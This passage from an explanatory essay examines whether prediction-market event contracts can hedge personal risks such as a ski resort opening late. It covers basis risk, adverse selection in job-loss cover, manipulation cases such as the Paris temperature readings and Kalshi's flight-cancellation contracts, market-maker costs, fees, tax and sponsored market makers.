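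Buyers must also know the size of their own loss. A Waterhouse VC newsletter gives the example of a New York bar that will lose $50,000 of profit if the Knicks basketball team misses the conference finals. The owner has to estimate how many home games are at risk and what each would bring in, after allowing for staff and stock already paid for. The bar buys 62,500 contracts at $0.20, so that the payout covers both the lost profit and the $12,500 cost of the hedge. It then breaks even if the Knicks miss the finals and is $12,500 down if they reach them. Buying 50,000 contracts would leave it $10,000 down either way, so the other 12,500 contracts are a bet against the home team.

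### A ladder of contracts for a graded loss

Most losses vary in size. Suppose the ski worker loses $500 for each week that the mountain opens late, up to four weeks. A single contract on a late opening pays the same amount whether the delay is one week or four. A ladder of contracts, each on a longer delay than the last, matches the loss more closely, as with the income thresholds for restaurant workers.

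The table compares three hedges, each sized to minimize variance. The first uses 1,050 contracts on a delay of at least one week. The second uses about 690 contracts on a delay of at least one week and 1,020 on a delay of at least three. The third uses 500 contracts on each of the four delay lengths.

| Delay | Chance | Loss | Payout, one contract type | Payout, two types | Payout, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
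| 1 week | 8% | $500 | $1,050 | $690 | $500 |
| 2 weeks | 5% | $1,000 | $1,050 | $690 | $1,000 |
| 3 weeks | 4% | $1,500 | $1,050 | $1,710 | $1,500 |
| 4 weeks | 3% | $2,000 | $1,050 | $1,710 | $2,000 |
| **Variance removed** | | | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Adding one more contract type removes most of the remaining mismatch, and the other two add little.

The ladder also divides the trading. If 100 workers use the single contract, its expected payouts total $21,000. The four-step ladder splits that amount into $10,000, $6,000, $3,500 and $1,500. The contract on a four-week delay gets only 7% of the money, so traders have little reason to quote a good price for it. A seller who charges one cent more than the contract's $0.03 value adds a loading of 33%, compared with 5% for a contract worth $0.20.

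A contract with a sliding payout can match a graded loss without splitting trading across several contracts. Some of the Indian policies had sliding payouts. One in Gujarat paid 100 rupees if rainfall was 40% below normal, 200 if it was 60% below, and up to 1,000 if there was no rain. Even a sliding scale can have large jumps. For the early monsoon at one station in Andhra Pradesh, the policy paid 10 rupees for each millimetre below 30, but 1,000 rupees if rainfall was below 5 millimetres. A farmer would have received 240 rupees for 6 millimetres of rain and 1,000 for 4.

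Finer scales are harder to explain. Karlan and colleagues chose a simple trigger even though it increased basis risk. In the second year, their policy paid after 12 dry days in a row or 7 wet ones, so 11 dry days in a row paid nothing.

### Losses that last longer than the contract

A mortgage can last 30 years and a career longer, but most event contracts are short. Gebele and Matthes studied 102,275 events outside sport on ten platforms up to August 2025 and found that the median market lasted just over one day. Some contracts run longer, such as those on the 2028 elections, but someone hedging a long-term risk will usually have to keep buying new ones.

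Each new contract has a new price. Suppose a borrower with a variable-rate mortgage pays an extra $1,500 in any year when interest rates are high. Rates are low now, and the chance of a high year is 10% after a low year and 80% after a high one. If contracts sell for their expected payout, covering the coming year costs $150. If rates rise, the contracts pay $1,500, but covering the following year then costs $1,200 because traders expect rates to stay high.

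| Strategy | Total cost if rates stay low for five years | Total cost if rates are high for five years |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | $0 | $7,500 |
| New one-year contracts every year | $750 | $4,950 |
| Contracts for all five years, bought now | $1,529 | $1,529 |

One-year contracts protect the borrower against an unexpected first bad year but leave most of the cost of later bad years uncovered. Buying contracts for all five years now solves the problem, if an exchange lists them and the borrower can afford $1,529 upfront.

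The borrower could get the same protection from one-year contracts by buying more of them, enough to cover this year's $1,500 and the rise in the expected cost of the next four years if rates go up, which is about $2,660. That would take 4,160 contracts, at a total price of $416. Few households could manage this without help, because they would have to redo the calculation every year, save most of any payout for later years, and have a good estimate of how long high rates tend to last.

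### Which contracts exist

A person can hedge this way only if someone lists a suitable contract. To find out which events get contracts, Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, examined 6,047 contracts on African and Latin American topics on Polymarket and Kalshi. From January 2022 to November 2025, the platforms listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, with about $54.4 million of trading, but only four directly on Sudan's civil war, with about $41,000.

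Adegbenro scored events from 0 to 4 on how easily an exchange can settle a contract on them. An event scores highly if it recurs in a standard form and if clear evidence, such as a final score or a certified vote count, decides the outcome. Sports contracts averaged 3.99, elections 3.98, politics and governance 2.52, and conflict 0.67. Rainfall and official inflation figures should score well on these criteria. Whether a worker's employer is in trouble would score poorly, and exchanges have other reasons to avoid contracts on one named person's job.

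To test whether easier settlement makes a listing more likely, Adegbenro drew up a separate list of 131 elections, referendums, coups and other political events, of which 52 had at least one contract. Events that were easier to settle got contracts somewhat more often, but the results missed both standards Adegbenro had set in advance. The listing rate for the easiest third of events to settle was 10 percentage points higher than for the hardest third, not the required 20, and the p-value was 0.056, not below 0.05 as required.

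An event does not get a contract just because it is easy to settle. Referendums are easy to settle, yet only 12% had a contract, compared with 35% of the coups, new conflicts and sudden departures of leaders. Public attention seems to matter too, and few personal risks attract much of it. More than half of these national events had no contract, so a late opening at one small resort would seldom get one unless somebody asked for it. Kalshi's on-demand service lets users request contracts, but at its launch it covered only rainfall.

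When several platforms list the same event, buyers should compare prices as well as terms. Gebele and Matthes found that only about 6% of events had an identical or closely related contract on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded of these, prices typically differed by 2% to 4% of the payout after trading costs. That is two to four cents a contract, at least as much as the ski worker's entire loading of two cents.

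## Private knowledge, carelessness and tampering

A contract on the holder's own loss, such as "this worker is dismissed by June", would remove basis risk because it would pay exactly when the worker needed the money. But the worker would know more about the event than the seller, and could also cause it by repeatedly arriving late.

### How private knowledge empties a market

Suppose 500 workers look alike to an outsider but belong to five equal groups, whose chances of dismissal by June are 2%, 4%, 7%, 12% and 25%. Each worker knows their own chance and would pay up to one and a half times their expected payout for protection. A seller who knows only the average chance, 10%, offers contracts at $0.10 each that pay $1 if the worker is dismissed by June.

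The 2% and 4% groups would pay at most $0.03 and $0.06, so they don't buy. The remaining buyers have an average chance of 14.7%, so the seller loses 4.7 cents a contract and has to raise the price. The higher price then drives out the next group.

| Price | Groups that buy | Average chance of dismissal among buyers | Seller's average result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.100 | 7%, 12% and 25% | 14.7% | −4.7 cents |
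| $0.147 | 12% and 25% | 18.5% | −3.8 cents |
| $0.185 | 25% | 25% | −6.5 cents |
| $0.250 | 25% | 25% | 0 |

This is adverse selection, the tendency of a trade to attract people who know the odds favor them more than the price implies. Four-fifths of the workers end up without protection, although each of them would have paid more than it costs to protect them. The problem could be worse in a real workforce, because risk also varies within the riskiest group. Once workers who have seen their names on a list start buying, the price has to rise again.

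### What workers know about their own jobs

Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, tested whether this explains why hardly anyone sells private insurance against losing a job. A worker will stay in the market only if they are willing to help pay for everyone at higher risk. If *p* is the worker's chance of losing the job and *E* is the average chance among workers at *p* or above, Hendren measures this burden as

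*T* = (*E* / (1 − *E*)) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*).

The formula uses odds because a buyer gives up money only if they keep the job. A market can exist only if somebody will pay a markup of at least *T* − 1. For the 7% group above, *T* is about 2.3, so those workers would have to accept a markup of about 130%.

The data come from a long-running survey of Americans over 50, which asked workers for the percentage chance that they would lose their job within a year and later checked whether they did. Hendren used 26,640 answers from 3,467 households. The average answer was 15.7%, but only 3.1% of the workers lost their jobs involuntarily. Workers overestimated their risk on average, but their answers still contained information that an insurer would lack. Among people of similar age, pay, occupation, industry and length of service, a worker whose answer was 10 percentage points higher was about 0.8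 points more likely to lose the job.

People also acted on what they knew. Households cut food spending by about 2.7% in the year before the main earner was unemployed, even though their income had not yet fallen. Non-working spouses were more likely to find work if their partner thought a job loss was likely.

Hendren estimates that workers with a relative risk aversion of 2 would pay a markup of 16% to 26% for insurance against job loss, based on how far their spending falls when they lose their jobs. The estimate is about 60% when based on how they prepare beforehand. An insurer would need a markup of at least 70% by a cautious method, and more than 300% by a method that makes stronger statistical assumptions. Hendren concludes that insurers could not sell this insurance at a profit at any price.

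That conclusion depends on the higher estimate. With a relative risk aversion of 3, the value used for the ski worker, the early cuts in food spending imply that people would pay a markup of about 87%, which is above the cautious minimum but far below 300%. The survey also covers older workers, although households with younger earners cut food spending in advance too.

Companies that tried to sell such cover had the trouble Hendren's estimates would predict. PayCheck Guardian started in 2008 and stopped selling policies in 2009. Industry consultants attributed this to customers knowing their own situation better than the insurer did. IncomeAssure later sold policies that topped up state unemployment benefits, and Hendren roughly calculates that its markup was more than 500%.

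### Why carelessness is a smaller problem

A worker who will be paid if dismissed has less reason to avoid dismissal, a problem called moral hazard. Hendren, following the economist Steven Shavell, explains why this alone can't prevent a market. Suppose each $1,000 of cover raises a worker's chance of dismissal by one percentage point. Cover of $100 then raises it by 0.1 points and costs the seller an extra 10 cents on average. Cover of $10,000 raises it by 10 points and costs an extra $1,000. This extra cost grows with the square of the cover, so a small enough policy is still worth selling. Small policies don't solve the problem of private knowledge, because the seller can expect to lose money on even $100 of cover for a worker who knows they are about to lose the job.

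### What insurers do and exchanges can't

Insurers have several defences. They ask applicants about themselves and set the price accordingly, which is called underwriting. Deductibles leave each customer with part of the loss, and waiting periods exclude losses soon after purchase. Insurers also ask for proof of loss, which helps them tell a dismissal from a resignation.

Even these tools have trouble with job loss. Much of a worker's risk changes from year to year, so past records don't reveal it. A waiting period helps, but people know about their risk well in advance. In Hendren's data, workers who lost their jobs within a year had rated their chance of job loss about 20 points higher than other workers had. For those who lost their jobs in the year after that, the gap was still about 9 points.

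On an anonymous order book, sellers can't question buyers or charge them different prices. A buyer can get around a deductible by buying more contracts. An exchange could imitate a waiting period by selling contracts in January that cover only dismissals after June. But event contracts are transferable, so a worker who hears bad news in May could still buy from an existing holder. Requiring proof of loss would remove one of the main attractions of an event contract.

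Exchanges check who their customers are and try to keep insiders out. Kalshi bars people from trading a contract if they have important non-public information about it or can influence its outcome. For a contract on one worker's dismissal, this rule would exclude the worker, the manager and probably most colleagues, leaving mostly strangers with nothing to hedge.

Kalshi's on-demand contracts are slightly closer to underwriting, because market makers see each request before they quote a price. But a customer apparently doesn't need a ticket to hedge against a concert's cancellation, so the request could come from a fan with a hotel booking or from the singer's driver, who may have inside information. Market makers may protect themselves by charging both of them more.

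### Flight cancellations

Private knowledge is less of a problem when a contract covers a shared event, because most customers know about as much as each other. But someone who would lose nothing from the event can buy the contract and then cause the event. Fear of this stopped Kalshi's first plan for flight-cancellation contracts in July 2026.

Kalshi had filed the plan with the CFTC and meant to start on 15 July. US exchanges can list many contracts by certifying that the contracts meet the rules, as Kalshi (2024) did for one on cabinet nominations. A contract may therefore be listed without officials having studied the risk of sabotage, although the rules forbid contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation.

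The contracts covered flight cancellations across a whole airport, and Kalshi banned airport security staff, airport officials and union officials from trading them. *Kalshi hits pause on flight cancellation contracts* (Roberts, 2026) reports that people on social media still warned that airport workers might collude or criminals might phone in fake threats. FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, also objected to Kalshi using its data to settle the contracts. Kalshi replied that the information was in the public domain, but by 16 July it had shelved the plan.

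SAN's *Stuck at an airport?* suggested that traders couldn't profit from a cancellation they caused, because the contracts covered entire airports. That is mostly true of a mechanic who grounds one plane, but a bomb threat can close a terminal. A ban on insiders also doesn't stop a hoaxer, who doesn't need a job at the airport to make the call. Criminal law is the stronger deterrent. Roberts was unsure how justified these fears were, given the stiff penalties for airport hoaxes.

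Later that month Kalshi returned with the much narrower two-day JFK contract. Kalshi would refund stakes after a bomb threat or cyberattack, and it opened the contract only to its roughly 1,000 institutional users, according to Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with new JFK airport wager*. These restrictions make sabotage much less attractive, but they also exclude ordinary travellers. The organisers of a conference on prediction markets had asked for the hedge, and Roberts wondered whether the deal was largely marketing. Kalshi said it was discussing similar contracts with freight and energy companies.

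By August Kalshi also had a contract on flight cancellations across the United States in a single week, and its listing named FlightAware as the source for the outcome. FlightAware sued over the use of its data and name, according to Claims Journal's *FlightAware Sues Kalshi Over Flight-Cancellation Markets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *FlightAware dropped its lawsuit against Kalshi after just one day* that the company dropped the case a day later but kept the right to sue again. A saboteur would struggle to change the national total, but that total is a poor guide to whether one traveller will get home from Denver. Trading in the contract came to only $1,842, according to Le (2026), in *FlightAware Drops Kalshi Lawsuit as CFTC Fight With New York Continues*.

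Gouker reported that Kalshi published instructions in November for requesting contracts on individual flights, then took them down the same day. Such a contract would match a traveller's loss most closely, but a pilot or a disruptive passenger could determine whether it pays out.

### A suspicious temperature reading in Paris

A cheat who can change the measurement may not need to cause the event. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, instruments at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded sudden, brief jumps in temperature. A handful of new accounts on Polymarket won large bets on the weather on those days, according to DL News. Total betting on each day's temperature was more than double the usual amount for that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

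Météo-France, the national forecaster, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. It reported physical findings from one instrument and suspicious sensor data, which are stronger evidence than well-timed bets alone. The investigation was still open at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026), so tampering remains a suspicion.

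False readings can hurt hedgers as well as gamblers. Suppose a café owner buys a contract that pays if the day's highest temperature stays below 18°C. If someone briefly warms the sensor to 18°C, the owner loses the payout even though the terrace was cold and empty all day.

The Weather Company, which supplies data for some of Kalshi's contracts, tries to prevent tampering by comparing readings with nearby stations and weather models. It also draws on more than 400,000 personal weather stations. These comparisons should catch a sudden jump at one sensor, but they may work less well for a contract on rainfall in a single square kilometre, where a local shower can make an accurate reading differ from those nearby.

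### A football club insured against relegation

In May 2026 the Spanish football club Osasuna risked relegation to a lower division, which would have cut its broadcasting income. Semafor reported that a Spanish club had bet against itself on Kalshi. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Controversy swirls over Spanish soccer club accused of using novel $600,000 Kalshi*, reported that Osasuna denied placing any bet. The club had bought insurance through the broker Howden. The policy cost €1.2 million and would have paid €6 million if the club were relegated, according to Protos' *La Liga club Osasuna reportedly used Kalshi to hedge relegation risk*.

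Semafor's *A soccer team bet against itself* explains that Game Point, a company that usually uses insurers such as those at Lloyd's of London, then passed on the risk through a trading intermediary, Greenlight Commodities. Kalshi said its exchange had offered a better price than reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Osasuna never knew about the Kalshi trade, according to Front Office Sports' *What Really Happened With the Spanish Soccer Team and Kalshi* (2026). The club lost to Getafe on 23 May but avoided relegation because the teams below it also failed to win enough points.

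A payout changes what a club gains from losing, whatever the club intended, although Semafor defended such trades in a later article by arguing that the difference between a hedge and a bet is intent. If relegation would cost a club €30 million, a €6 million payout would leave it €24 million worse off, with a weaker reason to win but no reason to lose. If the payout were €40 million, the club would profit from relegation.

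Players and owners can also have different interests. A defender who expects to join another club may lose little from relegation, so even a small relegation contract could give them a reason to make a deliberate mistake. Law professor Karl Lockhart gave Fortune a similar example, in which a basketball player hedges a championship bonus by betting against their own team.

Osasuna's policy had some protection against this, because the seller knew who the customer was and the league knew about the arrangement. A trader on an exchange seldom knows who is on the other side or whether the league has been told. Insurers could perhaps check the customer and then pass on the risk through an exchange, though traders there would still have to trust the checks.

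### Fit against protection from insiders

The more closely a contract tracks one person's life, the more likely it is that someone has private knowledge of the outcome or can influence it. The table shows this for job loss.

| Contract pays on | Losses it misses | Who might know more or interfere |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's dismissal | Almost none | The worker, the manager and colleagues |
| Mass layoffs at the employer | A dismissal when few others lose their jobs | Managers and anyone they tell |
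| A fall in average income in the occupation | Most individual bad luck | Very few people |
| A rise in national unemployment | Many losses confined to one trade or region | People who see the official figure early |

Contracts on local weather are easier to protect, because nobody controls the rain and few people can forecast it much better than a professional trader. A rainfall contract can therefore cover a very small area without giving its buyer much of an advantage, as long as the readings are reliable. The ski worker's contract is harder to protect because managers decide when the mountain opens. A contract on snow depth wouldn't depend on that decision, but it also wouldn't pay if a broken lift delayed the opening.

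### Would small position limits solve the problem?

A position limit caps how much of a contract one trader can hold. The ski worker needs only $2,000 of cover, and supporters of small hedging markets might argue that nobody would close an airport for that amount.

Suppose someone holds *N* contracts bought at price *q*, and tampering would make the event happen with probability *P*. If *C* is the cost of tampering, including the risk of punishment, the expected profit is

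*N*(*P* − *q*) − *C*.

Take *q* = $0.10 and *P* = 0.90, and suppose the risk of prison makes an airport hoax cost $100,000. The hoaxer would need more than 125,000 contracts to profit. Kalshi's *FLIGHTORD*, the terms for a contract on delays and cancellations at Chicago's O'Hare airport, limits each member to $25,000. If a limit of that size applies to the payout, the hoax loses money. If it applies to the purchase price, $25,000 buys 250,000 contracts and the hoax makes $100,000. Limits therefore need to cap payouts, especially for unlikely events, where a small stake buys a large payout.

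Tampering with an isolated sensor may be much cheaper. If it costs only $1,000, a person with 2,000 contracts can expect to make $600, and five friends with 2,000 contracts each who share the cost can expect to make $7,000 together. A position limit low enough to stop them would leave the ski worker without enough cover. Identity checks can make it harder for one person to open several accounts, but they can't easily detect a group of friends.

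Some people also break the rules for very little money. Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) describes a political candidate who traded on his own race. Kalshi made him give up $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. InGame's *Prediction Market News Live Blog* (2026) describes a larger case, in which Gabriel Perez, a former White House teleprompter operator who traded on what Donald Trump would say, had to surrender $107,539 and pay a $65,000 penalty.

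Position limits work well against carelessness, because its cost grows with the square of the cover. They work fairly well against tampering that is expensive or likely to end in prison, but they do little about private knowledge. In the example of the 500 workers, the price rises and the safer workers leave just as they would without a limit, whether each worker buys one contract or 2,000.

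## Who takes the other side, and what a small hedge costs

Anyone who sells the ski worker a contract risks selling to insiders too, and has to charge for that risk. An exchange also has to find sellers, which is hard when everyone who would lose from a late opening wants to buy.

### Where the sellers come from

Some risks have natural sellers. For example, a borrower who fears higher interest rates can trade with a saver who fears lower ones. But when a ski resort opens late, instructors, lift staff, hotels and cafés all lose money in the same weeks, so they would all want to buy "yes". If 100 people in the town each buy 2,000 contracts at $0.22, the sellers have to deposit $156,000. Golf course staff might sell because they benefit from a late opening, but they are unlikely to have that much spare cash between them.

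Most of the sellers will therefore be speculators, in a role close to an insurer's. A speculator who sells all 200,000 contracts expects to make $4,000 but has a 20% chance of losing $156,000. Insurers make such bets bearable by taking on many unrelated ones. Repeating the trade at 400 resorts would bring an expected profit of $1.6 million, with a standard deviation of about $1.6 million if the opening dates were independent. But a warm autumn delays many resorts at once. If the correlation between any two resorts is just 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about $10 million. The seller then needs either a lot of capital or plenty of business in risks unrelated to snow.

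Few large firms take the other side of these trades yet. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) cites a 2025 Kalshi statement that big institutional market makers accounted for only about 5% of matched bids. More than 2,000 smaller market makers, some of them individuals, supplied the rest. As of spring 2026, several of the largest stock-market trading firms had stayed out of these markets, partly because they had nothing to hedge their positions with.

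### The market maker's problem

A market maker in shares tries to buy at the lower quoted price, sell at the higher one and finish the day owning no shares. Market makers in event contracts mostly keep what they trade until settlement. Bartlett and O'Hara report that market makers on Polymarket held 92% of their positions to settlement in markets that depended on a single event. When 100 ski workers all buy "yes" on a snowfall contract, nobody sells the contracts back, and the market maker has no underlying asset to buy to offset the position.

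This makes informed traders much more expensive. A share dealer who sells to an insider might lose a few cents when the price moves. A market maker who sells "yes" at $0.22 to someone who knows that the mountain will open late loses $0.78. Let *a* be the share of contracts that go to buyers who know the event will happen, and let *p* be its probability as far as everyone else can tell. To break even, the seller must charge a markup of at least

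*a*(1 − *p*)

on each contract. For the ski worker's contract, that is 0.80*a*. A two-cent markup therefore covers the seller only if insiders buy no more than one contract in 40. If they buy one in ten, the markup has to be eight cents, which is a loading of 40%.

Real spreads are too narrow to cover the losses from much informed trading. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades in markets about companies, individuals, the economy and asset prices. On average, traders who accepted a quoted price paid about three cents more than the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. For a contract worth $0.50, three cents covers the seller's losses only if at most 6% of buyers are informed.

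Market makers stay in business because other customers overpay. In markets about one company or person, buyers of "yes" contracts overpaid by about 4.5 cents a contract on average, and market makers earned 1.91 cents a contract before fees. In markets on the economy and asset prices, where insiders are rarer, market makers earned 0.82 cents. In a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, members of his stepson's college fraternity traded on a tip that he wouldn't, yet market makers made $29,274 because so many other people had bought "yes".

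A market on one resort's opening date attracts few people who bet for fun, so hedgers themselves would have to cover the losses to insiders. Rainfall contracts have fewer insiders, but orders move weather prices more than prices in any other category Bartlett and O'Hara examined. The orders that move prices often bet on the wrong outcome, so the likely cause is a shortage of offers rather than inside information. A hedger's own purchase may therefore push the price up.

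Some of a market maker's costs also stay the same however little people trade. Someone has to write the contract's terms, find a data source, and update the quotes as forecasts change. Suppose this work costs $2,000 a season for one resort. That adds one cent to the price of each contract if 100 workers buy 2,000 contracts each, but ten cents, half of what the contract is worth, if only ten workers do.

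Existing markets are often that small. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines Kalshi contracts with at least $1,000 of trading up to April 2025. The median contract drew $8,982 in stakes, counting both sides. Each pair of opposing stakes totals $1, so a margin of two cents per pair would bring in about $180 on all that trading.

### The ski worker's bill

At $0.22 a contract, the worker pays $440 for protection worth $400 on average. The exchange then adds its fee. Kalshi's standard formula, which InGame (2026) checked on 1 September, is

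fee = 0.07 × contracts × price × (1 − price),

rounded up to the next cent. For 2,000 contracts at $0.22 it comes to $24.03, so the fee alone adds 6 percentage points to the loading. It is the same formula that Kalshi filed with the CFTC in its early years, although Kalshi's *Fees* warns that some markets have different charges. There is no further fee at settlement. The same order would cost $40 in fees through Robinhood, which charges two cents a contract, and paying by debit card would add about $9 on Kalshi.

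Lost interest matters less here because Kalshi pays interest on money in open positions. InGame gives the rate as 3.25% in one place and about 4% in another. At 3.25%, a worker who could earn 4% elsewhere would give up less than $1 on $440 over three months. On an exchange that pays no interest, the worker would give up $4.40.

The spread can be the largest cost. InGame reports spreads of 5 to 10 cents or more on thin markets, including obscure weather ones. If a contract is worth $0.20 and the best offers are $0.15 to buy and $0.25 to sell, the worker pays five cents more than it is worth.

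| Cost of 2,000 contracts | Price of $0.22 | Price of $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Markup over the average payout | $40 | $100 |
| Exchange fee | $24 | $26 |
| Interest forgone | $1 | $1 |
| **Loading before tax** | **16%** | **32%** |
| Average extra tax if the contract counts as gambling | $37 | $36 |
| **Loading after tax** | **26%** | **41%** |

A worker could post an offer to buy at $0.20 and wait, which would avoid the markup and cut the fee to under $6. But other traders are most likely to accept that offer after a good snow forecast, when the contract is worth less. After a bad forecast, the price rises above $0.20 and the worker has no cover just as it becomes more valuable.

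Changing plans is expensive too. Suppose the worker buys at $0.22, finds another job in October and sells the contracts at $0.18. The worker loses $80 on the price and about $45 in fees, which together come to more than a quarter of the original outlay. Frequent traders lose the most to fees. *Public Opinion as an Option* (Bhaskara and Jerfy, 2026) simulates a Bitcoin hedge that could adjust its Kalshi contracts every hour. The hedge lost roughly a fifth of its gains to fees, and an earlier version with hundreds of trades lost all of them. The simulation also assumed that offers were always available, which a ski worker can't count on.

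### Tax on the payout

The tax figures in the table depend on whether the law treats the contract as an investment or a bet. This has been unclear for event contracts, so it helps to work out both cases for a worker who pays federal income tax at 12%.

If the contract is taxed as an investment, the worker owes 12% of any profit. A loss reduces the worker's tax on other investment gains and on up to $3,000 a year of other income. The tax therefore shrinks both gains and losses, so the hedge is no worse value than it was before tax.

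If it is a bet, the worker still owes tax on a win, but can deduct losing bets only against winnings, and only by itemising deductions. Most Americans take the standard deduction instead. A worker who does so would owe about $187 on the $1,560 profit from a late opening, and could not deduct the $440 lost if the opening is on time. On average the tax costs the worker $37. It would be harsher on a ladder of contracts, because some of the rungs lose even in a bad year. From 2026, under a law passed in 2025, people who itemise can deduct only 90% of their gambling losses. Someone who wins $1,000 on one contract and loses $1,000 on another would owe tax on $100 despite making no profit.

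The worker can't deduct the lost wages in either case, but nobody pays income tax on wages they didn't earn, so the tax on the payout largely replaces the tax on the wages. Private expenses bring no such tax saving. A couple who spend $2,000 moving a rained-out wedding indoors can't deduct the cost, but they owe tax on the profit from a rain contract. At a 22% tax rate and a price of $0.22, they would need about 2,400 contracts to have $2,000 left after tax. A home insurance payout for storm damage, by contrast, is usually tax-free as long as it doesn't exceed what the owner paid for the property.

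Home insurers also charge a high loading. In an ordinary year, American insurers pay out roughly 60 to 70 cents in claims for each dollar of home insurance premiums, a loading of about 43% to 67%. The ski worker's hedge has a lower loading than that, even in the thin market. But the insurer's loading also pays for someone to inspect the damage, which removes most of the basis risk. And a high loading makes sense for a loss as large as a fire, which can destroy most of what a family owns. By the break-even rule derived earlier, a worker with $24,000 should stop buying protection against a $2,000 loss once the loading passes about 20%.

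### Rare events cost the most to insure

People who insure against rare events buy cheap contracts, which tend to be the worst value. On Kalshi, buyers of contracts costing ten cents or less lost over 60% of their money, according to Bürgi and colleagues. If each $1 spent brings back 40 cents on average, the loading is 150%.

Gamblers have long overpaid for outsiders in horse races, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. In an example from Bürgi and colleagues, a contract that wins 3% of the time costs $0.05, only two cents more than it pays out on average. For a hedger, those two cents are a loading of 67%. The person on the other side pays $0.95 and wins 97% of the time, for an average return of about 2%, which is hardly enough to attract more sellers.

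Fees add to the problem, especially for cheap contracts. Kalshi's fee, as a share of the price, is 7% × (1 − price). Buying through Robinhood costs two cents a contract in fees, which adds 40% to the cost of a $0.05 contract. Where prices move in whole cents, the lowest price is one cent, so protection against a one-in-200 event, worth half a cent per dollar of payout, costs at least twice what it is worth.

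Weather contracts look less overpriced in their last ten days before settlement than Kalshi contracts do overall. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a separate line to the profits on climate and weather contracts in that period. It implies that a "yes" contract priced at 5 cents was worth about 4.2 cents, a loading of 20%, while the line for all Kalshi contracts implies a value of 3.4 cents. At the ski worker's price of 22 cents, the weather line shows almost no overpricing.

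Hedgers usually need to buy earlier than that, though. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used trades from 2021 to 2025 to measure how prices compare with outcomes at different distances from settlement. The method converts prices and probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and fits

log-odds of the event = *c* + *k* × log-odds of the price.

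If *c* is zero and *k* is 1, prices are accurate. If *k* is above 1, the real chance is further from 50% than the price implies, so longshots are overpriced. For Kalshi weather contracts, *k* was 1.37 for trades more than a month before the close. The table shows what that implies if *c* is zero.

| Price | Implied chance of the event | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 1.7% | 188% |
| $0.10 | 4.7% | 113% |
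| $0.22 | 15.0% | 47% |

These loadings are a rough guide, because *c* can shift them and Le attributes about half the variation in *k* between groups of trades to noise. The median weather market had 74 trades. Within two days of settlement, *k* fell below 1 for weather, so longshots had become underpriced. A couple who wait until Thursday to insure a Saturday wedding may get fair odds, but if the forecast is bad they will pay $0.80 for each dollar of cover.

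More trading doesn't seem to remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it at every level of trading volume on Kalshi. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of Polymarket, longshot buyers did worst in the markets that had already attracted the most money, losing 28.72% before fees.

Hedgers may be able to avoid some of the overpricing by choosing which side of a question to buy. In the company and personal markets that Bartlett and O'Hara studied, "yes" was too expensive at every price level, which made "no" a bargain. A resort's opening date is one company's decision, so a market on it may follow the same pattern. If it does, a worker should prefer "no" on an early opening to "yes" on a late one, even though both pay out if the resort opens late.

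### A sponsored market maker

If too few people want to sell, a sponsor can fund an automated market maker, a computer program that always offers to sell. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known one, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Buterin's "info buyers" would fund this kind of market maker.

The program keeps track of how many "yes" contracts (*y*) and "no" contracts (*n*) it has sold, and calculates

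*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The sponsor chooses *b*, which controls how quickly the price moves, and a large *b* means that even big orders barely move it. Starting from a price of *p*, buying *N* "yes" contracts costs

*b* × ln(1 − *p* + *p*e^(*N*/*b*)).

With *b* = 8,000 and a starting price of $0.20, the ski worker's 2,000 contracts cost 8,000 × ln(0.80 + 0.20 × e^0.25), or about $442. The purchase raises the price to about $0.24. The worker pays almost the same as in the original example and doesn't have to wait for a seller.

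The sponsor's largest possible loss is *b* × ln(1/*p*), which is about $12,900 here. The sponsor loses this much if traders keep buying until the price is close to $1 and the mountain then opens late. If they push the price to zero and the mountain opens on time, the sponsor loses about $1,800.

The sponsor can lose at most $12,900, but the expected cost is much lower. If the ski worker is the only customer and the chance of a late opening is 20%, the sponsor takes in $442 and pays out $400 on average, for an average profit of $42. The sponsor loses money on average only when traders know more than the starting price reflects. Suppose trading stops in September, when the best forecasters will put the chance at either 10% or 30%, each equally likely beforehand, and will move the price to match. The expected loss is then about $260. If trading continues until everyone knows the outcome, the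 expected loss is about $4,000. A sponsor who wants to help hedgers should therefore close the market before most of the news comes in.

Choosing *b* means trading the sponsor's exposure against the hedger's price.

| *b* | Cost of the first 2,000 contracts | Loading | Sponsor's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $591 | 48% | $3,200 |
| 8,000 | $442 | 10% | $12,900 |
| 32,000 | $410 | 3% | $51,500 |

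*Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) points out that a market maker of this kind should expect to lose money in proportion to the liquidity it offers unless someone subsidises it.

The program also doesn't solve the problem of everyone wanting the same side. With *b* at 8,000, a second ski worker pays $534 for the same cover, and a tenth pays $1,457. Speculators have to sell between these purchases to bring the price back down.

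A sponsor that risked $12,900 on each of 3,000 local contracts would have $39 million at risk, and an exchange that requires full collateral would make it deposit all of that. The sponsor's expected loss would be about $780,000 if every market closed early, and $12 million if they all stayed open to the end. That money goes to the best-informed traders rather than being destroyed, but the sponsor still has to provide it. At a price of $0.22, a worker with $12,000 gains about $60 from a hedge that fits perfectly, so a market that costs its sponsor $260 needs at least five such workers before the benefit to hedgers exceeds the subsidy.

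### Making thin markets cheaper

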